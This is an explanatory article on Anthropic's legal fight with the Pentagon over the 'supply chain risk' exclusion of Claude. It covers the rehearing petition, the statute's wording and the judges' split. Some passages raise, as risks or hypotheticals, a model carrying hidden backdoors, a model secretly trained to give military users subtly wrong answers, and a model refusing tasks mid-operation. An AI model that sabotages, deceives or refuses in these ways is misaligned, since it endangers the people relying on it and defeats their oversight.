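# Anthropic's request that the full appeals court rehear its Pentagon case

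## How Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached the full appeals court

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write code and can carry out tasks with little supervision. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War) declared Claude a risk to its supply chain. It barred Claude from its own systems and from the work that contractors do for it. Anthropic challenged this exclusion in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, or D.C. Circuit. On September 25, 2026, a panel, the group of three judges that ordinarily decides a federal appeal, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

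On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the court for rehearing. The same three judges can reconsider the case, or the court can grant rehearing en banc, a new hearing before all its active judges.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), an article on an AI news site, gives the fullest public account of the filing and divides it into four arguments. First, Anthropic argues that the majority misread the procurement law behind the exclusion, so that the Pentagon can now use the law against any contractor without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Second, it argues that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the majority wrongly excused this as harmless. Third, it argues that constitutional due process separately entitled it to notice and a chance to respond before the Pentagon labeled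 it a security risk. Fourth, it argues that the exclusion violated the First Amendment because it was retaliation for the company's public statements on AI safety. Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the majority stretched a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to cover, by presumption, any company with a government contract.

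The court had not announced a decision on the petition by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

### The contract and the two restrictions

The best-documented account of how the two sides fell out comes from a parallel case in California, which Anthropic won in August. Judge Rita Lin described the company's dealings with the government at length in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither side disputed most of those facts.

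US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months, then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work.

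All of this took place under Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms that set out what customers may not do with its models. The military's version was looser than the commercial one, allowing, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited the two uses at the center of the case, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. As the D.C. Circuit described such warfare, Claude itself would pick out a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike.

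In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Under that clause, only the law would limit what the military did with the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

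Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, Amodei objected that Anthropic did not believe Claude could yet do the job reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of monitoring that Congress did not have in mind when it wrote the existing laws. If so, a promise to stay within the law would not resolve the concern, which helps explain why Anthropic did not see the all-lawful-uses term as a compromise. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

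On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the negotiating demand general policy. An AI strategy memorandum issued that day instructed the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, relying on press reports, instead traces the demand to an inquiry from Anthropic about how the military was using Claude, which made officials worry that the company might try to limit their use of it. It also mentions reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. If the inquiry was about that operation, it came too late to explain the demand, since by Lin's account the Pentagon had been pressing for the clause since the fall, but it could still have hardened the Pentagon's position.

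### From the deadline to the exclusion

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. The only detailed description of the meeting comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, but the government did not contest it. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He also said the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" it.

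Anthropic then had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the all-lawful-uses term. Hegseth said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. The Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later found these threats hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as a danger to the country under the first and as a company the country needs under the second.

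Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Donald Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced, also on social media, that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That ban was much wider than the one the Pentagon later issued in writing under section 4713.

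On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic received the notice by email on March 4. The two sides were still negotiating. That morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with a memorandum from two days earlier in which Michael had described Anthropic as a hostile company. Anthropic first saw the memorandum on March 19, after going to court.

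In a March 6 memorandum, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, or by early September. (Lin dates the memorandum March 5; Anthropic and the appeals court give March 6.) It also told contracting officers to write the ban into current and future contracts. The Pentagon also canceled the $200 million agreement.

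### What the exclusion does

The legal basis for the exclusion is section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Congress passed FASCSA so that agencies could keep out information technology that endangers national security. The judges' first disagreement was over whether the law covers a supplier with no hostile intent.

To use section 4713, an agency head must find in writing that national security requires the step to reduce supply chain risk and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The supplier ordinarily gets notice and a chance to respond first, though the agency head may delay both for an urgent national security interest. After making these findings, the agency can take what the statute calls covered procurement actions. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the appeal,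 the agency can exclude the supplier from its contracts, find that the supplier is not a "responsible source," which makes it ineligible for contracts and subcontracts with the agency, and forbid other contractors to use the supplier as a subcontractor.

Hegseth took all of these actions at once and applied them to all covered procurements and all of Anthropic's products. Anthropic therefore cannot sell anything to the Pentagon, and contractors may not use Claude on Pentagon jobs, though they may still use it for other customers.

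Anthropic also points to a risk beyond the Pentagon. FASCSA created a council of agencies, including the Pentagon, to manage supply chain risk across the government. A designation by one member could start a process that ends with all of them excluding the supplier. As far as Anthropic knows, no agency had used section 4713 against a supplier before.

### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Hegseth invoked a second law on the same day. Section 3252 of title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk when buying equipment for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or commanding forces. Section 4713 applies to information technology more generally. Both designations arose from the same dispute and relied largely on the same paperwork, but Anthropic could not challenge them in the same court.

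Under 41 U.S.C. § 1327, FASCSA's provision on judicial review, a company has 60 days from notice of a section 4713 action to file a petition for review in the D.C. Circuit, and no other court can hear the challenge. A petition for review asks an appeals court to examine an agency's decision without a trial court ruling first. No comparable rule prevented ordinary trial courts from hearing a challenge to the section 3252 designation. So on March 9, five days after the notices arrived, Anthropic filed in two courts. It petitioned the D.C. Circuit to review the section 4713 action, which Hickey (2026) reported that afternoon in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. In the federal district court in San Francisco, it challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media directives of February 27.

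The cases then ran side by side, before different judges and under different statutes.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Step |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Both | Anthropic files its petition for review in the D.C. Circuit and its lawsuit in California |
| March 26 | California | Judge Lin temporarily blocks the section 3252 designation and the February 27 directives |
| April 2 | Ninth Circuit | The government appeals Lin's order; the two sides later agree to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit rules |
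| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | The panel refuses to suspend the section 4713 exclusion but speeds up the case |
| May 19 | D.C. Circuit | The panel hears oral argument |
| June 24 | D.C. Circuit | The panel joins a second Anthropic petition to the first |
| August 27 | California | Lin rules for Anthropic and sets aside the section 3252 designation |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | The panel upholds the section 4713 exclusion, 2–1 |
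| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic files the rehearing petition |

Because the statutes are separate, Anthropic's win before Lin did not undo its loss in the other court. The exclusion under section 4713 stayed in force while Lin was blocking the designation under section 3252.

### The April 8 order

On March 11, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would suspend the exclusion while the case went on, or, failing that, a faster timetable. In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who later decided the case, refused the stay but granted the faster timetable.

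A court deciding whether to grant a stay considers whether the party requesting it has made a strong showing that it will probably win, and whether that party will suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. The court weighs these against any injury to the other side and the public interest, which count as one factor when the other side is the government. The judges did not decide whether the party requesting the stay would probably win. They called the legal issues "novel and difficult," found almost no precedent on them, and decided the motion on the balance of harms.

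In weighing the harms to each side, the judges found that Anthropic faced a real but mostly financial loss. The loss was irreparable because Anthropic could not recover the money from the government if it won. The judges were less sure how large the loss was, citing Amodei's public statement that the "vast majority" of customers would feel no effect and some evidence that the publicity had brought Anthropic new users. They also counted the First Amendment injury as financial, because Anthropic had not shown that the exclusion was keeping it from speaking while the case went on.

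The judges also considered that a stay would force the Pentagon to keep relying on "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a major conflict. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for regular updates, and the two had publicly fallen out. The judges sided with the government after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom," the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology in wartime.

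Anthropic told the California court that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. That estimate assumed that every restriction would stand, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on any dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. Lin had already blocked both by April 8, leaving the D.C. Circuit with only the narrower section 4713 exclusion, so the judges' view that the risk was contained does not really contradict Anthropic's much larger figure. The judges did allow that the losses could become significant if other agencies followed the Pentagon's lead.

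Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He also described it as a "stay" allowing the designation, but the court had denied a stay. The court had not decided whether the exclusion was lawful, and it had said that Anthropic's challenges were substantial.

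The judges also gave both sides three questions to answer in their briefs. Two concerned the court's power to hear the case. Section 1327 provides for review of "covered procurement actions," and it was unclear whether the Pentagon had taken any yet or had only determined that it could. Anthropic replied that Hegseth's notice had imposed all of the covered actions with immediate effect. The remaining question was whether, and how, Anthropic can affect how its models work before or after it delivers them to the Pentagon.

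### Argument and decision

The panel heard the case on May 19, ten weeks after Anthropic filed it. Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, pressed Anthropic's lawyer on whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's judgment at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On June 3, before the ruling, the Pentagon reconsidered the exclusion at Anthropic's request and kept it. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision as a precaution, which is why the case carries two docket numbers. A presidential memorandum issued that month, also before the ruling, separately addressed part of the underlying worry. It required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend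 on, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

The panel ruled on September 25. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote the majority opinion, which rejected all of Anthropic's challenges. In their view, the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a risk that the statute covers. They held that prompt notice after the exclusion, with a fair opportunity to contest it, satisfied due process. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

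Henderson disagreed with the outcome and argued in a dissent that section 4713 is aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it, not at a contractor that openly insists on its own terms.

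## Whether a supply chain risk requires hostile intent

The panel split over the meaning of "manipulate" in section 4713, which lets an agency exclude a supplier when someone might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic openly limits what customers may do with Claude and trains the model to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could exclude the company without showing that it wished the country any harm. If manipulation has to be underhanded, section 4713 does not cover what Anthropic did, and the exclusion is unlawful however the court resolves the notice and free speech claims. Henderson concluded that it does have to be underhanded, so she never ruled on the First Amendment claim, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) points out.

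### The definition in section 4713

The statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713(k)(6), which the D.C. Circuit quoted in its opinion, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may do certain things to an information technology product. The person does not have to be foreign or an enemy of the United States, and the wording does not exempt the product's own maker.

The risk is that the person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" any of ten aspects of the product, from its design to its retirement. Tampering therefore counts whether it happens at the factory, in transit or in a software update years later. "Otherwise manipulate" is a catch-all for acts that the more specific words miss.

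The person must also act "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or is used, or the information stored on it. "So as to" can mean "in order to" or "with the result that." The difference matters for accidents, such as a botched update that crashes a military network. It matters less for Anthropic, which intends that nobody use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The judges disagreed about whether a company that deliberately withholds a function must also have a bad motive, or hide what it is doing, before an agency can treat it as a risk.

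### The majority's reading

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that opposes the ruling, gives the dictionary meanings on which Katsas and Rao relied. With those filled in, their argument runs:

1. A supply chain risk exists if any person may manipulate the design or operation of a product so as to deny its function, use or operation.
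2. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control," and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow." Neither meaning includes a motive.
3. The other verbs in the definition do not add a requirement of bad motive or secrecy.
4. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing things Anthropic wants to prevent, and these have sometimes blocked tasks that government users requested.
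5. Using Claude therefore carries a supply chain risk, however well Anthropic means.

Katsas had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions," but he thought them irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Bot Mutiny quotes this passage from the opinion.

This argument relies on ordinary meaning. Judges usually start from what a statute's words meant to ordinary readers when Congress passed it, and they hesitate to add conditions that Congress left out. The wording of section 4713 gives that approach some support. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate," so it evidently knew how to require malice.

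The majority's reading also addresses a practical worry. If a system refuses to do its job in the middle of an operation, the people relying on it are in the same danger whether its maker is a front for a foreign spy agency or a conscientious American company. The only outside brief supporting the government, from a conservative think tank, made much the same point. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarizes the brief as arguing that a vendor that can withhold or change critical technology can endanger operations without intending sabotage.

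"Manipulate" can mean to handle something skillfully, as a surgeon manipulates an instrument, or to rig it, as a trader manipulates a market. The majority chose the neutral sense, but a dictionary cannot show that Congress did too. The meaning of "deny" is also in doubt. In computer security, the word usually refers to cutting users off from a system, as in a "denial of service" attack. Anthropic's contracts had always prohibited the two uses at issue, and it is not obvious that a company denies a customer something it never agreed to supply.

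The neutral sense also makes the definition very broad. "Otherwise manipulate" appears in it twice, once for what the person does to the product and once for the effect. If the majority's meaning applies in both places, a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone will control a product's design to control its operation, which every software company does. The word "maliciously" would also stop mattering, because a company that innocently introduced an unwanted function would still have manipulated the design. Courts try to avoid readings that make some of a statute's words redundant.

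### Henderson's reading

Henderson, whom President George H.W. Bush appointed, had made her doubts plain in May. "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," she said at oral argument, according to Bloomberg Government. Her dissent deals only with the statute, and it reasons from the words around "manipulate":

1. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function."
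2. A word in a list takes some of its meaning from its neighbors.
3. The neighboring words describe acts of subversion, and the law's history indicates that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors."
4. "Manipulate" therefore covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means."
5. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly and enforced them openly, so it did not pose a supply chain risk.

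Lawyers have two old rules for this kind of reasoning. Under *noscitur a sociis* ("it is known by its associates"), judges read an ambiguous word in light of the words around it. Under *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), they read a catch-all phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those listed.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Yates v. United States* (2015) shows how these rules work and why they often fail to settle an argument. Prosecutors charged a fisherman who had thrown undersized fish overboard with violating a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. The fisherman won, even though a fish is a tangible object. Four of the five justices on the winning side reasoned that "tangible object," next to "record" and "document," means an object that people use to record or preserve information. Justice Elena Kagan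 replied in dissent that records and documents are also alike in that they can serve as evidence, as a fish can.

Someone defending the majority could answer Henderson in the same way. Planting malicious code and stealing data are typically deceptive, but they also take control of a product, or its contents, away from the agency that uses it. If the listed acts have loss of control in common, a maker's refusal to let its product do a job looks much more like the rest of the list. "Extract data" is the hardest item for Henderson to explain, because Congress did not qualify it and software companies routinely and openly collect customer data. Still, most readers would take it to mean stealing data, because it appears in a law about supply chain security, between "maliciously introduce unwanted function" and "otherwise manipulate."

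Under Henderson's reading, the catch-all could still cover acts that don't fit neatly under the more specific words, such as swapping in counterfeit parts or secretly corrupting the data used to train a model.

Katsas was right that good motives should not excuse tampering, and this is the majority's best argument, but Henderson's test does not excuse tampering either. An engineer who opposes a war and secretly disables a missile guidance system has sabotaged it, and an agency should be able to guard against that engineer. Henderson's test covers this case because the act is subversive and hidden. Her complaint about Anthropic's treatment depends on the company's having told the Pentagon what it would and would not allow, not on its motives being good. "What, not why" is a good reply to Anthropic's broadest argument, that the law requires ill intent, but a weaker reply to a dissent that is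 largely about how the supplier acts.

Henderson also thought the majority had deprived the word "risk" of meaning. Under what she called its "sterilized" definition, a contractor that is able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon dislikes is certain to manipulate the product, so an agency would have nothing left to predict. This is a fair point about the contract terms, which the Pentagon knew in detail. But the majority could answer that the Pentagon could not tell from the terms how Claude would behave in practice. A dispute had already arisen over whether they prohibited using Claude in one overseas operation.

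### The wording of the older law

The California court had ruled a month earlier that the Pentagon could not use section 3252 against Anthropic. That law has its own definition of a supply chain risk, and Congress clearly modeled the definition in section 4713 on it, with small but important changes.

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
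| Specific acts | Sabotage; maliciously introducing unwanted function | The same, plus extracting data |
| Catch-all act | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Effects | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology generally |

When Congress borrows a definition and changes some of the words, judges usually presume that it wanted a different result. "Adversary" suggests an enemy and "subvert" suggests undermining something from within, and neither word fits Anthropic well. "Any person" covers everyone, and "manipulate" can have a neutral meaning.

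The panel could therefore say, as Bot Mutiny reports, that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. A company that is not an adversary that might subvert a system can still be a person that might manipulate one. The government had argued along these lines on September 3, in a filing that MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) quotes as calling the two designations "distinct agency actions." Anthropic itself had described section 4713 as "a different statutory authority" in the related-cases statement of its brief.

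Anthropic nonetheless says in its rehearing petition that the panel's decision conflicts with the California ruling. That claim is hard to maintain on the meaning of "supply chain risk," since the two courts were interpreting different wording. It is stronger on free speech, because both courts looked at largely the same evidence of the Pentagon's motives.

The comparison hurts Anthropic's position more than Henderson's. In its March request for a stay, Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the definition to guard against hostile states and "other bad actors," and stressed that it was an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries. The change from "an adversary" to "any person" weakens an argument based on who the supplier is. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, made a similar argument about section 3252, that Congress designed it to deal with foreign adversaries,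 and that section's wording helps the argument.

Henderson relied instead on what the supplier does. Congress could have had good reason to drop "adversary" without wanting to cover open restrictions. Under the old wording, an agency might have had trouble acting against a careless subcontractor that criminals had infiltrated, or an American employee with a grudge. "Any person" covers both without settling what the person must be doing. The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" is harder for her to explain, because the verb describes the conduct. She can answer that Congress kept "sabotage" and "maliciously" beside it, and that even in its unfavorable sense "manipulate" is broader than "subvert," since someone can rig a system without undermining it.

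### What Congress had in mind

If the text can bear both meanings, the obvious next step is to ask what Congress intended. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority consulted a dictionary on key points even though Congress had explained which threats concerned it. Judges call such material legislative history, which includes hearings, committee reports and floor speeches.

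The events of the period support Frazier. Congress barred federal agencies from using software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, in December 2017. In August 2018 it restricted purchases of equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, and that December it passed FASCSA. The earlier measures named foreign companies over fears of spying. FASCSA gave agencies a standing procedure so that Congress would not have to legislate against each company. Nothing in this history suggests that anyone was thinking about an American supplier whose license terms the government found too strict.

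Textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words Congress enacted rather than what its members hoped to achieve, usually reply that both chambers and the president approved the text, not the hearings, and that a long record usually contains a helpful remark for either side. Justice Antonin Scalia made a related point in *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), where a unanimous Supreme Court held that a ban on sex discrimination at work covered harassment between men, although Congress was hardly thinking of that when it passed the law. Scalia wrote that statutes often "go beyond the principal evil" that prompted them, and that courts must apply what they provide. On that view, Kaspersky and Huawei explain why Congress acted in 2018 but don't limit what it enacted. Congress could have limited the law to foreign or hostile companies by keeping the word "adversary," but it took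 the word out.

In the same passage, Scalia qualifies his point in a way that helps Henderson. He describes laws as reaching beyond the original problem to "reasonably comparable evils." The panel divided over much the same question, whether a published restriction is reasonably comparable to a Russian back door.

Frazier accepts that legislative history does not decide a case by itself, and notes Kagan's remark, "We're all textualists now." In her *Yates* dissent, where she thought the text was clear and the history agreed with it, Kagan compared citing legislative history to putting "extra icing on a cake already frosted." But Frazier also observes that Supreme Court justices of different schools have recently looked beyond the text. The history is most useful to Anthropic if the full court finds "manipulate" ambiguous. A judge who thinks "any person" and "manipulate" are plain will probably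 not consider the history.

### Four cases

Suppose a foreign company sells the army routers with a hidden back door that lets the company's government read military traffic. This is a supply chain risk on either reading, because someone has maliciously introduced an unwanted function so as to surveil. A judge would not need the catch-all to reach that conclusion.

Suppose an American company licenses mapping software on the published condition that nobody use it to choose bombing targets. Henderson would say that section 4713 does not apply. The majority's answer probably depends on whether the company can do anything besides sue. A contract clause does not by itself arrange or control how a program works, so a company that hands over a copy and keeps no technical control over it arguably has not manipulated anything. Henderson described the majority's rule as covering a contractor "willing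 and able to enforce" its restrictions, and a company without technical control may not be able to. But if the software checks in with the company's servers and can lock out a user who breaks the terms, it fits the majority's definition.

A routine update is a harder case for the majority. An office software company might drop an old file format that one Pentagon bureau still uses, because maintaining it costs too much. By the dictionary meanings, the company has manipulated the product's design so as to deny a function, and its innocent reason is no defense. Reading "so as to" as "in order to" could exclude the update, since the company acted to save money and the lost function was a side effect. But Anthropic could say the same of its restrictions, which it adopted for the sake of safety. That reading would also make the supplier's ultimate purpose relevant, and the majority ruled out asking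 "why" a supplier acted. Henderson would leave the update out of the definition unless the company had disguised what it was doing.

The fourth supplier, which trains an AI model to refuse requests for help with weapons, is close to the real case. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it treated the restrictions Anthropic encodes in the model as a reason for finding a risk. On the majority's reading, such training is manipulation even if the developer announces it openly. Since other AI developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, the definition would cover many of Anthropic's competitors. On Henderson's reading, the law does not cover openly announced refusals, but it would cover a developer that secretly trained its model to give military users subtly wrong answers, even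 if the developer acted from conscience.

Henderson's line has a drawback, because a warning from the developer does not help an officer much if the model refuses a request at a bad moment. The warning does help the buyer, since an agency that knows about a restriction can buy something else. This addresses the problem well for the Pentagon's own purchases, but less completely when Claude is a component in a contractor's product, because the Pentagon may not know it is there. Even then, the Pentagon could write its requirements for AI components into the contract without declaring anyone a security risk.

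### How much power this gives the Secretary

In its petition, Anthropic objects mainly to the breadth of the majority's reading. According to Bot Mutiny, it argues that the rule "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors." The "others" are presumably the heads of other agencies, who have the same authority under section 4713. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

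Henderson wrote that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat." Normally a supplier that refuses the government's terms loses the sale. Under section 4713 it can also lose its subcontracts on other companies' Pentagon jobs, which for some technology firms may be worth more than the direct contract. CCIA similarly complains that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

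Even Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which backed Anthropic's request for a stay, accepts that Congress gave the Pentagon "substantial power to mitigate supply-chain risks." So the objection has to be that the majority removed the limits on that power, and the phrase "virtually unchecked" somewhat overstates that objection.

Several limits remain. The law applies only to information technology, so a Secretary could not use it against a boot supplier. The agency head must make the written findings on necessity and milder measures. The supplier can challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit, and the Constitution still applies. A Secretary who excluded the office software company over its file format would find it very hard to show that the exclusion was necessary.

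These limits are weaker than a narrow definition would be. Judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but they defer heavily to the military on whether a particular risk is serious enough to act on. CCIA quotes the majority as calling for "more deference" on questions involving "assessments of national security." A court applying a narrow definition could rule that the law doesn't cover an open restriction, whereas under the majority's definition the parties would have to argue about necessity and alternatives, where the Pentagon usually has the advantage.

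The Pentagon could have looked at how contractors were using Claude and banned only the uses that worried it. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of checking each contractor's uses. That makes some sense, given how many contractors the Pentagon has. But a total ban is nearly always quicker and cheaper to run than a partial one, and if that satisfies the requirement, few suppliers will ever be able to show that the agency should have done something milder.

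## What evidence the Pentagon had that Claude was a risk

The majority read section 4713 to require the Pentagon to show only that Anthropic might stop Claude from doing something the military wanted, not that Anthropic meant any harm. Most of the Pentagon's original written case was instead about the danger that Anthropic would access a military system and disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot do this, and Judge Lin found that the government had not rebutted that evidence. The government came to rely more on what Anthropic builds into Claude before delivering it, and the D.C. Circuit accepted a version of that argument.

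### What Anthropic can change, and when

The D.C. Circuit identified three kinds of restriction on Claude, and the first is training. A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers its developer adjusts during training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests and to follow a written set of principles it calls a constitution. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the court that these principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom." This helps the Pentagon's case, because a model trained to respect privacy might refuse a surveillance task even if no contract forbids it.

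In her judgment for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin also described three layers of protection and gave more detail about Claude Gov, the version the military used. The layers are Claude's training, software that monitors commercial Claude for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes step in, and Anthropic's usage policy, which contained the two restrictions. These layers work differently in Claude Gov.

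| Restriction | In Claude Gov | Anthropic's control after the Pentagon installs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Sets how the model responds, with fewer refusals of classified work than in commercial Claude | None over the installed copy; Anthropic can only train a replacement |
| Monitoring software | Records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything | None; Anthropic cannot see the scores |
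| Usage policy | A promise by the customer | None in practice; Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude or enforce the policy technically |

If an analyst had used Claude Gov to monitor Americans in breach of the contract, Anthropic would probably not have known. The model might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic could not have intervened.

Under Secretary Emil Michael disputed part of this account in a declaration to the D.C. Circuit. He listed ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery and mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access to an installed model, and that they would work under its supervision. An engineer with access could do damage, but so could the staff of any contractor that services a military system, and the Pentagon decides who gets access.

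### The Michael memorandum

Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in the four-page memorandum that called Anthropic a "hostile party," which the company first saw on March 19. Anthropic describes it as undated, but the government's index to its evidence gives the date as March 2. Michael, who wrote this analysis of the risk, was also the Pentagon's chief negotiator and had spent three months arguing with Anthropic over the contract. The Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer relied on the memorandum in recommending the exclusion to Hegseth. Lin found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2.

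According to Michael, Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto" over the military. Bot Mutiny quotes his warning that the company could "alter system guardrails and model weights." He feared it might disable Claude or change the model's behavior in the middle of a battle. He also wrote about "drift," meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and about backdoors hidden inside a "black box."

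In one passage of the memorandum, Michael used the phrase "deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade," which comes from section 3252, not section 4713. Section 3252 is the older law, and it requires an adversary. Michael seems to have had it in mind when he wrote the memorandum, which would explain why he spent so much of it portraying Anthropic as an enemy.

Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations from a "potentially manageable" business problem into an unacceptable threat. He blamed Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, its demand for a role in approving operations, its hostility in the press and its questions about one military operation.

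Nobody disputes that Anthropic refused the all-lawful-uses term. The government told the California court that it would have taken none of the challenged actions if Anthropic had agreed. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit panel likewise called a refusal by Anthropic the "impetus" for the exclusion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) includes an excerpt of the order.

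Anthropic argues that this admission undermines the rest of the memorandum, because signing a contract would not make a saboteur safe. A real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and then done the damage in secret. This reply to the "hostile party" charge is convincing, but it is weaker against the majority's theory, which does not require a saboteur. A supplier that has agreed to all lawful uses has a reason not to train its model to refuse lawful tasks, so the clause would somewhat reduce the risk of refusals.

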